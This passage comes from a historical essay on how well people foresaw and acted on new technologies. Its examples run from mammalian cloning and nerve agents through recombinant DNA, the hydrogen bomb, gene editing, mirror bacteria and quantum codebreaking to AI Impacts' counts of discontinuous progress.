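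McGrath and Solter's explanation was that a mammal's nucleus changes irreversibly very early in development. This was reasonable for mice, whose embryos switch on their own genes at the two-cell stage, sooner than those of many other mammals. But they had tested only one species, and they had put the nuclei into fertilized eggs. Later work suggests that removing the nuclei from a fertilized egg also removes many of the proteins that could have reset the transferred nucleus. An unfertilized egg still has those proteins available.

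Steen Willadsen, a Danish embryologist working in Cambridge, used unfertilized sheep eggs. In 1986, two years after the claim of impossibility, he reported live lambs cloned from embryos of eight or more cells. Other researchers soon cloned cattle from embryos. Many mouse biologists had lost interest by then, and people who worked on farm animals made most of the progress.

The next challenge was to use cells that had already specialized. Keith Campbell, at the Roslin Institute near Edinburgh, thought that many transfers failed because the nucleus and the egg were at incompatible stages of cell division. He and Ian Wilmut starved the donor cells of nutrients so that they stopped dividing before the transfer. They used this method to produce two lambs, Megan and Morag, from embryo cells grown in the laboratory, and published the result in March 1996.

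Dolly, a sheep cloned from an udder cell of a six-year-old ewe, was born on 5 July 1996. The Roslin team had made 277 reconstructed eggs, which yielded 29 embryos fit to implant and one lamb. At that success rate, a team that gave up after 100 eggs would have had about a 70% chance of producing no lamb, and might well have concluded that nobody could clone an adult mammal. In 1998 a group in Hawaii reported cloning dozens of mice by injecting nuclei from adult cells into unfertilized eggs. Simple nuclear transfer therefore worked even in the species McGrath and Solter had studied.

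The warning time for Dolly was 44 years counting from the frogs of 1952, or ten years counting from Willadsen's lambs. Anyone who followed the research had good reason to expect further progress. The public had hardly any warning, because Roslin kept Dolly secret until February 1997 while the team prepared its paper.

### Nerve agents

In the 1930s, military chemists mostly worked with First World War gases, such as mustard gas and phosgene. They had no particular reason to expect nerve agents, which are far more poisonous, though nobody seems to have declared them impossible.

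Gerhard Schrader was looking for new insecticides at the German chemical company IG Farben. In December 1936 he prepared a compound, later known as tabun, that killed insects extremely well. The next month he and an assistant were accidentally exposed to a tiny amount. Their pupils shrank, they had trouble breathing, and they needed weeks to recover. German companies had to report discoveries of possible military value, so the army learned of tabun in 1937 and made the research secret. Schrader's group found a more poisonous relative, sarin, in 1938. Both compounds block an enzyme that the body needs to switch off signals from nerves to muscles.

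Germany began large-scale production of tabun in 1942 and made about 12,000 tonnes. The Allies missed some clues and identified the weapon only in April 1945, when they examined captured shells. In 1932 two chemists in Berlin had published a report that related substances caused breathlessness and dimmed sight. British scientists studied some of these substances during the war but found nothing as deadly as tabun. According to historians of chemical warfare, a captured German chemist also told British interrogators about a new agent in 1943. British specialists did not take the report seriously enough to act on it.

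The Germans made the opposite mistake, believing that the Allies knew about the new agents when they did not. In May 1943 Otto Ambros, an IG Farben director, told Hitler that the Allies probably knew about them, because the basic chemistry had appeared in publications and patents. By some accounts, German experts also noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on related compounds. The papers were missing because the Americans were keeping their work on the insecticide DDT secret. Flerov had used the same kind of evidence to work out, correctly, that the Americans were building an atomic bomb.

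There was no warning time before the discovery, because Schrader's first sample was already a working poison. Turning it into a weapon took longer, so the German government had more than five years between the discovery and large-scale production, not much less than the warning time for the atomic bomb. The Allies could have used those years to develop treatments and protective equipment, but they did not learn that the agents existed until more than eight years after the discovery.

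### How the judgements went wrong

| Judgement | Time until events refuted it | Warning time for the technology | Mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilbur Wright, 1901: no flight for fifty years | Just over 2 years | 94 years | Extrapolated from his own difficulty |
| Newcomb, 1903: no practical flight with known materials | 8 weeks to the first flight, 2 years to a practical aeroplane | 94 years | Trusted an impossibility argument with a weak premise |
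| Physicists after 1957: no superconductors above about 30 kelvin | About 30 years | None | Trusted an impossibility argument with a weak premise |
| McGrath and Solter, 1984: no mammals cloned by simple nuclear transfer | 2 years for embryo cells, 12 for adult cells | 44 years | Trusted an impossibility argument with a weak premise |
| Nerve agents: no judgement | Not applicable | None | Had no question to ask |

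Wilbur knew more about gliders than almost anyone, but that also made him feel every setback. Chanute saw the same glides and had a better guide, because he compared them with what other people had achieved. Rutherford made a similar mistake to Wilbur's when he judged atomic power by the machines he knew. In August 1901, Wilbur could not have known how much of his trouble came from wrong data and could disappear as soon as someone took better measurements.

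The impossibility arguments were more useful because they included reasons that other people could check. Newcomb compared flight with squaring the circle, which mathematicians had proved impossible with ruler and compass. That proof covers every possible construction, but Newcomb's law covered only enlarged copies of a single design. McGrath and Solter had likewise tested only one species and one kind of egg. A careful reader could have found the gap in both cases at the time. The gap in the superconductor argument was harder to see because the theory had explained ordinary superconductors so well.

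Finding a gap in the experts' arguments would not have shown that the technology was near. A reader who noticed that Newcomb's law allowed other designs would still have needed the Wrights' data to know that one of them would fly in 1903. Someone who doubted the 30-kelvin limit on superconductivity in 1980 would have had thousands of compounds to try and little idea which to choose.

Outsiders had even less evidence from which to foresee nerve agents. Experts had not publicly dismissed the idea, researchers had not publicly made it a goal, and the few relevant observations were scattered through papers on other subjects. Lists of failed predictions leave out cases like this because nobody made a prediction.

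## Which dangerous technologies were recognised early enough to act on?

In at least five cases, scientists recognised a danger while there was still time to act. Sometimes they agreed to stop, and sometimes a government or a single researcher went ahead anyway.

| Technology | Warning | Arrival | What people did in between | Did it matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Summer 1971 | 1972–73 | Postponed the most worrying experiment, then paused a class of experiments and wrote safety rules | It changed how laboratories worked, but may have prevented little harm |
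| Hydrogen bomb | Discussed from 1942, opposed in October 1949 | November 1952 | Debated it in secret for three months, then built it | Hardly |
| Heritable human gene editing | 2015 | November 2018 | Issued statements calling for restraint | It did not stop the first births, but later laws may have deterred others |
| Mirror bacteria | December 2024 | Not yet | Held meetings and discouraged the research | Too early to tell |
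| Quantum codebreaking | 1994 | Not yet | Developed new encryption and began to install it | Yes, though the work is late |

### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined together from different sources. In December 1970 Janet Mertz, a graduate student of the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, began work on SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in some animals. According to Yi (2025), her proposal to put the virus's DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, began to alarm other biologists in the summer of 1971.

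Mertz described the plan that summer during a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, where Robert Pollack, a young cancer researcher, worked. Pollack phoned Berg in June and urged him not to do the experiment. A history republished by the Center for Genetics and Society reports that Pollack later compared the situation to the days before the atom bomb. He feared "a real disaster" if one of the viruses in use turned out to cause cancer in people.

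Berg postponed the experiment. In 1972 his laboratory joined SV40 DNA to bacterial DNA in a test tube but did not put the result into bacteria. The next year, other researchers in California found a simple way to copy foreign genes inside *E. coli*, and many laboratories could soon do it. Pollack's call came only a year or two before the technique worked.

In April 1974 Berg met seven scientists at MIT, including James Watson and David Baltimore, and they drafted an open letter asking biologists to pause some recombinant DNA experiments until an international conference had assessed the hazards. *Science* published it on 26 July. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as universally observed and the first voluntary one in the history of science. In 1939 Szilard had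 failed to persuade physicists even to stop publishing.

About 150 scientists, along with lawyers and journalists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They replaced the moratorium with rules that matched the precautions to the estimated risk. For riskier experiments, biologists would use sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and they would not do the most dangerous experiments. In 1976 the US government issued binding guidelines for the research it paid for, and it relaxed them within a few years.

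Critics have argued that none of this was necessary. Watson, who had signed the letter, soon decided the alarm was a mistake. No one is known to have fallen ill from recombinant DNA research of the kind that worried Berg, but that may be because the precautions worked. Better evidence comes from a test in the late 1970s, when American government scientists put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and exposed mice to the bacteria. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. Biologists have since done similar experiments for decades under much weaker rules, so Pollack's fear was probably wrong.

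The concern about recombinant DNA was still reasonable in 1971, when nobody had tested whether the danger was real. Grace notes in a case study of Asilomar that the technology was only a few years old in 1975 and progressing quickly. The moratorium lasted seven months and delayed some research that turned out to be safe. That seems a small loss for finding out, although the rules that followed were a greater burden on laboratories.

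The other criticism is that the meeting was too narrow. Its organisers concentrated on laboratory accidents and left out biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people, although some scientists had worried about engineering people from the start. According to the history magazine Distillations, Mertz, thinking of Nazi experiments, feared in 1971 that success could be a step towards eugenics. The narrow agenda probably made it easier to agree within a few days, but it left the harder questions for later.

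### The hydrogen bomb

Physicists discussed the hydrogen bomb ten years before anyone tested one. A hydrogen bomb gets much of its energy by fusing light nuclei. Robert Oppenheimer's group of theorists considered the idea at Berkeley in the summer of 1942. In October 1945 Edward Teller, its chief advocate, wrote to Fermi that if the bomb was possible, people could only "retard its completion by some years".

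The Soviet Union tested its first fission bomb in August 1949, earlier than most American officials had expected. The US Atomic Energy Commission then had to decide whether to begin a major effort on the hydrogen bomb, which physicists called the "Super". Its memorandum on the question, printed in the US State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, describes a weapon that would obliterate 100 square miles or more, an area equal to a circle over eleven miles across.

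The commission consulted its scientific advisers, whom Oppenheimer chaired, and they met on 29 and 30 October. In its report, the General Advisory Committee (1949) unanimously opposed an all-out effort to develop the bomb, even though it judged that an imaginative and concerted attack on the problem had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years.

They disagreed about what the United States should promise. Six members, including Oppenheimer and Conant, thought it should never build the weapon. They argued that if the Soviet Union built and used one, the Americans could retaliate just as effectively with their large stock of fission bombs. Fermi and Rabi called the Super "an evil thing considered in any light", but made their opposition depend on other countries. They wanted the United States to invite other nations to join a pledge not to build it, and thought existing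 instruments could probably detect a test by anyone who broke the pledge.

There was also a practical objection to building the hydrogen bomb. Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb* points out that in 1949 it was not at all clear that the weapon was feasible, while work on it would certainly take resources from fission bombs.

President Truman overruled the committee on 31 January 1950. Within months, new calculations showed that the design that physicists had been pursuing since the war would probably fail. Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a workable approach in early 1951, and the Americans tested it on 1 November 1952. The explosion released as much energy as about 10 million tons of TNT, roughly 500 times as much as the first fission bomb.

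The warning time for the hydrogen bomb was ten years if counted from the first discussions of fusion, but less than two if counted from the approach that worked. Truman decided to pursue the bomb when there was a general idea but no sound design. Oppenheimer later said that the 1951 approach was so technically attractive that it ended the argument about whether to proceed, which suggests that opposition is easier to sustain while a weapon still looks doubtful.

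In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, York, a physicist who had directed an American weapons laboratory, compared the American and Soviet programmes and concluded that the committee's advice appeared to have been basically correct. The Soviet Union tested a comparable design in November 1955. If the Americans had waited until August 1953, when a less powerful test showed that Soviet physicists were using fusion, and had then taken the same two years and nine months, they would have had a bomb in May 1956. This would have been about six months after the Soviet Union, and they would have had a large stock of fission bombs in the meantime.

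This supports the committee's claim that waiting would have been tolerable. It doesn't show that a pledge would have prevented the weapon, because Soviet physicists had started work on their own design by 1948. Teller may have been right that nobody could do more than delay it. But the United States never made the offer Fermi and Rabi proposed, so nobody knows how the Soviet government would have answered.

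### Heritable human gene editing

Human genetic engineering, which the Asilomar organisers had left off their agenda, became practical about forty years later. In 2012 biochemists showed that they could direct CRISPR, part of a bacterial defence system, to cut DNA at a chosen place. Doctors can use it to treat a patient's own cells without the changes being inherited, but a child born from an edited embryo may pass the changes on to later generations.

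In early 2015 several groups of scientists publicly called for restraint, and in April a Chinese team reported editing human embryos that could not develop into babies. That December experts at an international summit in Washington concluded that it would be "irresponsible" to make heritable changes until people knew more about the risks (Duhaime-Ross, *Scientists shouldn't edit the human gene pool, expert panel decides*, 2015). They did not want a permanent ban, and they allowed research on embryos that would not be implanted.

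In November 2018, just before the second summit in the series, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had tried to make them resistant to HIV, which could be prevented by much safer methods. *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Foong, 2025) summarises a talk by the Stanford law professor Henry Greely about what followed. There was a third edited embryo, He Jiankui served three years in prison, and China changed its law. He now continues to do gene-editing research without government support.

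The interval from the 2012 discovery to the births was about six years and five months, almost the same as the warning time for the atomic bomb. But this time there was no war, the basic research was public, and He Jiankui needed a small team and a fertility clinic rather than about 100,000 workers. He also ignored an explicit warning.

The 2015 statement could not stop He Jiankui because no one was responsible for enforcing it. Several American scientists had heard about his plans, and some advised him against them, but none spoke out publicly. Biologists who broke Berg's 1974 moratorium would have had trouble publishing their results or getting grants, whereas He Jiankui expected the births to make him famous.

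More countries now forbid heritable genome editing. It is banned in the United States, across Europe and in much of the rest of the world (Flinn, *Gene Therapy Organizations Call for 10-Year Ban on Heritable Genome Editing*, 2025). On 27 May 2025, three organisations representing gene and cell therapy called for a 10-year moratorium (Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium*, 2025), though BioNews points out that their call has no legal force. They repeated it in November because companies were trying to make the idea respectable and claiming that the technology was ready (ISCT, *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing*, 2025).

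The technology has improved. In June 2026 a Columbia University laboratory reported work on human embryos using base editing, which changes single letters of DNA without cutting both strands. Knoepfler (2026), in *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries*, called the work exciting but wanted a temporary moratorium on using edited embryos to start pregnancies. In August Smith and Hunt (2026), in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, argued for waiting at least ten years because medical need is lacking, safety is unproven, and questions of ethics and governance are unresolved.

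Better methods may eventually resolve the safety concern, so the argument about medical need is likely to matter more. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can already have their embryos tested and choose an unaffected one. Editing embryos would help the few who cannot produce an unaffected one, and people who want to improve healthy children. Scientists have no special authority to decide whether those uses are acceptable. *A Reset for Bioethics* (2025), by the organisers of a summit that year, makes a similar point and calls for discussions that no longer put science and technology first.

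### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. Living things build DNA and RNA from right-handed units and proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Nobody has made one, but some researchers had started working towards it, partly out of curiosity and partly because mirror molecules break down slowly in the body and might make good drugs.

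On 12 December 2024 Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues published *Confronting risks of mirror life* in *Science*, with a technical report of about 300 pages. They were concerned that immune systems, which recognise bacteria partly by the shapes of their molecules, might fail to recognise mirror bacteria, whose molecules are reversed. Viruses and other natural enemies of bacteria might also fail to recognise them. According to *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, by McCarty and Moorhouse, the report warned that mirror bacteria could spread across the world, fatally infect people and drive some plants and animals to extinction.

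Adamala and colleagues estimated that the ability to create mirror life was "likely at least a decade away" and would take large investments and major technical advances. They recommended that researchers not try to make mirror bacteria, and that funders not pay for attempts, unless strong evidence emerged that the bacteria would be safe. Some of the group had been interested in making mirror cells themselves and gave up that aim.

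One objection is that a mirror bacterium would starve because it could not digest most of what ordinary bacteria eat. The usual reply is that some nutrients have no handedness and would suit both kinds. Nobody can say with confidence how well a mirror bacterium would grow outside a laboratory. Scientists at Asilomar could resolve a similar uncertainty by testing the bacteria in a sealed room, but testing a mirror bacterium would require first creating the organism that researchers fear. McCarty and Moorhouse conclude that it is best to leave the question unanswered.

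Chemists who work with mirror molecules also worry that alarm about mirror organisms will obstruct useful research on individual molecules. A single mirror protein is quite different from a mirror organism because it cannot reproduce. But making a mirror organism would require many of the same molecules, so at some point a rule that protects research on them will also help someone make the organism. Scientists have not agreed where that point is.

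The warning may also have told dangerous people about something they would never have considered. This would be a strong objection if the work were cheap. As long as it needs large investments and major advances, publicity probably does more to discourage the few laboratories capable of it than to help anyone else.

The scientists behind the warning planned meetings for 2025 at the Institut Pasteur in Paris, the University of Manchester and the National University of Singapore. More than a year after the warning, Ireland (2026) was still asking in *Danger in the mirror* what steps people were taking to prevent a catastrophe. There seems to be little disagreement about whether to build a mirror bacterium, but people have had to give up almost nothing for that agreement so far, and it will be harder to keep if the necessary methods become cheap.

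The estimate of at least a decade also needs some caution, because it assumes that effort stays near its 2024 level. The date depends heavily on effort, as it did with the atomic bomb.

### Quantum codebreaking

In 1994 the American mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer, if anyone could build one, would break most of the encryption that now protects the internet. One widely used system, RSA, relies on a number N that is the product of two large primes. Anyone can use N to encrypt a message, but only someone who knows the primes can decrypt it, and ordinary computers take far too long to find them.

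Shor's method finds a number's prime factors by first finding the period of a repeating pattern. To factor 15, it starts with another number, such as 7. The powers of 7 leave remainders of 7, 4, 13 and 1 when divided by 15, and then the pattern repeats, so its period is 4. Raising 7 to half the period gives 49, and the numbers on either side are 48 and 50. The largest number that divides both 48 and 15 is 3, and the largest that divides both 50 and 15 is 5, so the prime factors are 3 and 5. For a number with 617 digits, the size now in common use, no ordinary computer can find the period. A quantum computer could, because it can process many powers at once in a way that makes the period stand out. A version of the method also breaks elliptic-curve encryption, the other widely used kind.

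It was therefore clear from the start how a quantum computer could break RSA, but there was uncertainty about the machine itself. Quantum computers store information in qubits, which are very prone to errors, so engineers have to combine many physical qubits to get one reliable "logical" qubit. Estimates of how many physical qubits it would take to break RSA have fallen quickly.

| Date of estimate | Physical qubits needed to break RSA-2048 | Running time | Hardware |
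|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | Like existing chips, but much larger |
| 2025 | Just under 900,000 | Under a week | Like existing chips, but much larger |
| 2026 | Under 100,000 | Nearly a month | Needs many long-distance connections between qubits |
| 2026 | About 13,000 | Days or longer | Atoms that engineers can move around, with slow operations |
| October 2026 | 22,593 | 3.14 days | "Cat" qubits, which suppress one type of error |

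Most of these figures come from Żarski, Miszczak and colleagues (2026), in *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications*, and from *Brace for impact* (2025), a study of quantum attacks that its authors later updated. The last is from *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026). The first two are the easiest to compare because they assume similar hardware. The requirement fell by a factor of about twenty between them. The lower numbers depend on machines that may be harder to build. Żarski and colleagues say existing quantum computers have hundreds to a few thousand physical qubits, so even on the most favourable figures nobody is close to breaking RSA this way.

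Breaking elliptic-curve cryptography would take a smaller quantum computer. In March 2026, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues estimated in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* that fewer than half a million physical qubits could break a common 256-bit curve in about twenty minutes. With some of the computation done in advance, the attack would take about nine minutes, less than the average time Bitcoin needs to record a payment, so a thief could redirect a payment before it was recorded.

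Babbush and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, withheld their method and released a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical technique that let other people check that the method existed without learning what it was. They argued for telling the public how near the threat was without giving attackers instructions. Żarski and colleagues report that other researchers openly published a method needing comparable resources about three months later, in June. Even so, the public was warned before the details were published, which physicists in 1939 had no way to arrange.

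The defence against quantum codebreaking is encryption based on different mathematics. NIST, the US standards agency, asked for candidates in 2016. *Q-Day has already begun. Are you ready?* (Caballar, 2026) reports that Cloudflare, which handles about a quarter of internet traffic, began work on the problem the next year. NIST published its first three standards in August 2024, thirty years after Shor's discovery. The delay was partly useful because it gave cryptographers time to find flawed candidates. They broke one in 2022 with an ordinary computer, and in July 2026 the designers of another withdrew it after an attack.

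Organisations also need years to replace their old encryption. In June 2026 President Trump ordered US agencies to finish by 2035, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems. Whether that is soon enough depends on how long their secrets have to last, because a spy can record encrypted messages now and read them later. The cryptographer Michele Mosca put this as a simple inequality. If x is the number of years a message must stay secret, y the number of years needed to replace the encryption, and z the number of years until someone has a suitable quantum computer, there is a problem when

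x + y > z.

Segal (2026), in *What the NSA's Post-Quantum Encryption Warning Really Means*, says that people have assumed a quantum computer able to break current encryption might arrive in five to ten years. An agency that takes four years to replace its encryption, and whose messages must stay secret for ten, needs its current encryption to hold for fourteen years, so on that assumption some of what it sends today is already compromised.

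### A threat from another direction

On 2 December 2026 US security agencies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption in current use. The agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*), but told operators of classified and military networks to speed up the change to post-quantum encryption. Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased AI models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics and have always existed, but the new standards do not share them.

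Neither the government nor the companies have said which systems are affected. The guidance told operators to remove certain methods, and Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred from these that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Matishak and Martin point out that the guidance doesn't say this, and that the government does not currently approve any of those methods for national security systems. Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* on 3 December, before the companies' statement, that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. The statement confirmed that weaknesses exist, but not that anyone can use them to read messages.

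The first serious threat to some RSA and elliptic-curve encryption seems to have come from mathematics, although people planning to replace it had mostly watched the progress of quantum computers for thirty years. Their preparations are still useful because the replacement does not depend on the mathematics that has turned out to be weak. NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it remained confident in its new standards, and asked organisations to move to them faster. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own switch forward by several years, to the first half of 2027.

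Secrecy has made the danger harder for outsiders to judge. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complains that the cryptographers who know the details cannot discuss them, so the public has to rely on hints. He fears that a rushed change would cause new failures. He also cites a Reuters report that the National Security Agency has stopped the companies' research on breaking encryption and that the agency wants to see the results first if any of it resumes.

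### What made it possible to act?

Fission at first had the same four advantages as these technologies: a visible mechanism, a small community, open research and the absence of war. By February 1939 newspapers had described the mechanism, the two laboratories leading the work on neutrons were publishing freely, and the war was still seven months away.

| Technology | Mechanism visible to outsiders | Who could build it | Research | Rivalry between states |
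|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | From January 1939 | A few governments | Open until 1939–40 | War from September 1939 |
| Recombinant DNA | Yes | A small but growing number of laboratories | Open | Little |
| Hydrogen bomb | In outline | Two or three governments | Secret | Cold War |
| Heritable gene editing | Yes | Many laboratories and clinics | Mostly open | Little |
| Mirror bacteria | Yes | Nobody yet | Open | Little so far |
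| Quantum codebreaking | Yes | A few companies and governments | Mostly open, less so in 2026 | Yes |

A moratorium is more likely to hold in a small community because it fails as soon as one member breaks it. Suppose each laboratory able to do an experiment has a 1% chance of going ahead despite a moratorium, independently of the others. With five laboratories, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%. With 300, it is about 95%. The numbers are invented, but the example illustrates why near-universal agreement could protect people from an expensive technology, which few laboratories can afford, but not from a cheap one like gene editing.

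Of these technologies, the hydrogen bomb had the fewest possible builders, but they still built it. Each government feared that the other would get it first, so restraint looked dangerous. Szilard's French colleagues had much less to fear from the physicists at Columbia than Truman had from Stalin, but they too doubted that everyone would keep to an agreement. Berg's request was easier to accept, because a biologist who waited seven months lost only some time and perhaps some credit.

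Open research helps people see a technology's dangers, but it also helps anyone who wants to use the technology despite them. He Jiankui learned about CRISPR from the same journals as the scientists who warned against using it on embryos. Open publication works better when organisations can defend themselves against the danger, as with the new encryption, because they don't have to wait for others to show restraint. The main obstacle is that they have to pay now for protection against a threat they may not face for years.

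### Failing to foresee and failing to act

Some of these outcomes were failures to act, though they look like failures of foresight. People had sound reason to expect the technology but didn't take the precautions this called for. In a failure of foresight, they would have had no such reason.

The Allies failed to foresee nerve agents, and almost everyone failed to foresee fission before December 1938. But Lyman Briggs had the MAUD report's forecast of an atomic bomb in 1941 and failed to act on it, leaving the report in his safe. The birth of gene-edited babies in 2018 was also a failure to act, since experts at the 2015 gene-editing summit had described almost exactly what He Jiankui went on to do. Better forecasts would not have stopped him, but a law, a funder or a colleague willing to report him might have.

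The slow replacement of old encryption is another failure to act, though a partial one. In Segal's view, the recent American and British warnings concern a familiar problem that people have not prepared for well enough. The weaknesses that AI found are harder to classify, because cryptographers have always known that a mathematical advance might weaken a system but had no particular reason to expect one in 2026.

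The hydrogen bomb fits neither description well. Truman had a clear warning and a fairly accurate forecast, and he chose to build the weapon. If that was a mistake, he misjudged what goal to pursue or what Stalin would do.

It is also easy to blame people too much in hindsight. How much action a warning justifies depends on how probable the danger is and how burdensome the response would be. Fermi's estimate was 10%, and on that basis he was willing to run a cheap experiment but not to keep the subject secret. Berg had no better evidence that his experiment would cause cancer, but he stopped anyway. Berg's caution was probably unnecessary and Fermi's confidence was mistaken, but neither man could have known that when he had to decide.

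## How common are sudden arrivals?

The atomic bomb, the aeroplane and Dolly the sheep are famous partly because they surprised people, so using them to estimate how often technologies arrive suddenly would introduce selection bias. A fair estimate would start from a list of technologies compiled for another purpose and count the surprises on it. Nobody seems to have done exactly that, but researchers have counted sudden jumps in performance and checked how many old forecasts came true.

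AI Impacts, a small research group, made the most detailed count of jumps in its *Discontinuous progress investigation*, which it began in 2015 and largely finished in 2020. The group looked for discontinuities, meaning single advances that matched many years of progress at the earlier rate on some measure of performance. It took candidates from its own knowledge, online searches and members of the public, who could earn a bounty for good suggestions. For each candidate, the researchers chose something to measure, such as the height of the tallest building or the amount of cotton one person could clean in a day, and collected historical figures. This produced 38 trends in about 21 areas.

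The researchers converted each jump into years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. If a new device reaches 800, the 200-unit gain equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. Only five years have passed, so the device is 95 years early. If a record had been growing by a steady percentage, they projected that growth forward instead of a straight line.

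They found 88 jumps equal to at least ten years of progress on the previous trend, but many were in trends so short or noisy that the next record could have been almost any value. Grace, who wrote up the results, judged that only ten events were worth more than a century of progress on a clearly established trend.

| Event | Date | Measure | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | About 2650 BC | Height of tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
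| The steamship *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Size of largest ship | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable | 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable | 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Greatest altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
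| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| Superconductor containing yttrium | 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

### The jump in explosives

Engineers compare explosives by relative effectiveness, the weight of TNT that does the same work as one unit weight of the explosive. Chemists took about a thousand years to raise it from roughly 0.5 to 2, a doubling every 500 years. The Nagasaki bomb of 1945 had a relative effectiveness of about 4,500, counting the weight of the whole weapon. Going from 2 to 4,500 requires just over eleven doublings, which would have taken about 5,600 years at the old rate.

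AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses more exact data and puts the jump at about 7,000 years of earlier progress. The figure depends heavily on the assumed trend. If effectiveness had risen linearly, by 1.5 every thousand years, the jump would equal three million years. On any of these assumptions, nobody could have predicted the bomb by extending the trend in explosives.

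The jump disappears when measured by cost, and there is no sign that the first nuclear weapons made explosive power cheaper. In 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. Making one more bomb of the Nagasaki type cost about $16,800 for each ton of TNT it could replace, or about $111,000 if the cost of the whole programme is divided among the nine bombs built by 1946. The comparison slightly favours TNT, because the nuclear figures cover a finished weapon and the TNT figure covers only the explosive.

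AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that progress may be smoothest on the measures people care about most, because they work hard to find every small improvement. The larger study gives this some support. Sixteen trends in secondary features of products, such as the size of ships, averaged 4.6 jumps each. Six trends in how well products served their main purpose had two jumps in total, and neither equaled a century of progress at the previous rate. But six trends is a small sample, and cost per ton is unlikely to have mattered most to an air force that could now destroy a city with one aircraft.

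The bomb also had no cheap early versions that could have provided intermediate points in the trend. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* argues that physicists discovered the possibility when a bomb was already worth its cost, so the Americans tried to build one almost as soon as they realized it was feasible. This fits the American decision fairly well, but the German authorities considered the same possibility in 1942 and decided not to pursue it.

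### How far the count can be trusted

Twelve of the 38 trends AI Impacts studied, or 32%, contained at least one clear jump worth more than a century of progress at the previous rate. On average, a trend had about a 0.1% chance of such a jump in any year, or about 5% over fifty years. But AI Impacts warns that it picked trends it thought likely to contain jumps, so its figures give at most "a loose upper bound" for similar technologies.

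How far ahead of its time a technology appears also depends heavily on which curve the researchers extended. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years early if ships had been growing by a steady percentage. A curve that rises towards infinity in the late 1860s fits the records of the Royal Navy's largest ships better, and on that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. The second curve fits the past well but would have been useless as a forecast, since about forty years passed before anyone built a ship that was larger by most measures.

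Jumps often came with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Grace found sharp changes in the rate in fifteen trends, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump is a reason to expect faster progress afterwards, as happened with superconductors.

### Why a jump need not be a surprise

The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the fastest liner, but aeroplanes had not suddenly become faster. In 1903 the Wrights' machine could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding liner in 1909, so if it had been able to cross the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But it could not fly anywhere near the 1,600 miles required. Aeroplanes became faster over the sixteen years it took them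 to gain that range, and the transatlantic record reflected none of this improvement until the first crossing.

With missiles, the laws of motion made a jump unavoidable. A ballistic missile has no power for most of its flight, so it has to start fast enough to coast to its target. Ignoring the air and the curvature of the Earth, a missile launched at 45 degrees with speed v lands at a distance of

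v² ÷ g,

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second per second. To cover 1,600 miles, v has to be about 5 kilometres a second, which gives a speed over the ground of about 8,000 miles an hour. The previous record in the study belonged to an airliner of 1945 that flew at about 330 miles an hour. The first missile able to cross the Atlantic therefore had to beat that record by a factor of more than twenty, however gradually engineers had improved their rockets. The Soviet R-7 averaged about 11,000 miles an hour. Grace points out that anyone who saw rocket speeds rising faster than aeroplane speeds could have predicted the jump.

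With fission, forecasters had no rising trend to watch. But once physicists knew how much energy each fission released, they could see that any fission bomb would be an enormous advance over existing explosives. In 1940, Frisch and Peierls used a few pages of calculation to predict a jump of about the right kind.

Most of the ten events probably did not greatly surprise experts at the time. Several attempts to lay an Atlantic cable had failed before one worked, a newspaper had offered a prize for the Atlantic flight, and a bridge to New Jersey could not have been built in secret. Nuclear weapons and the new superconductors are the clearest exceptions. The list also omits some real surprises, such as the Wrights' first flight, which broke no speed record, and the cloning of a sheep, which does not belong to any obvious trend.

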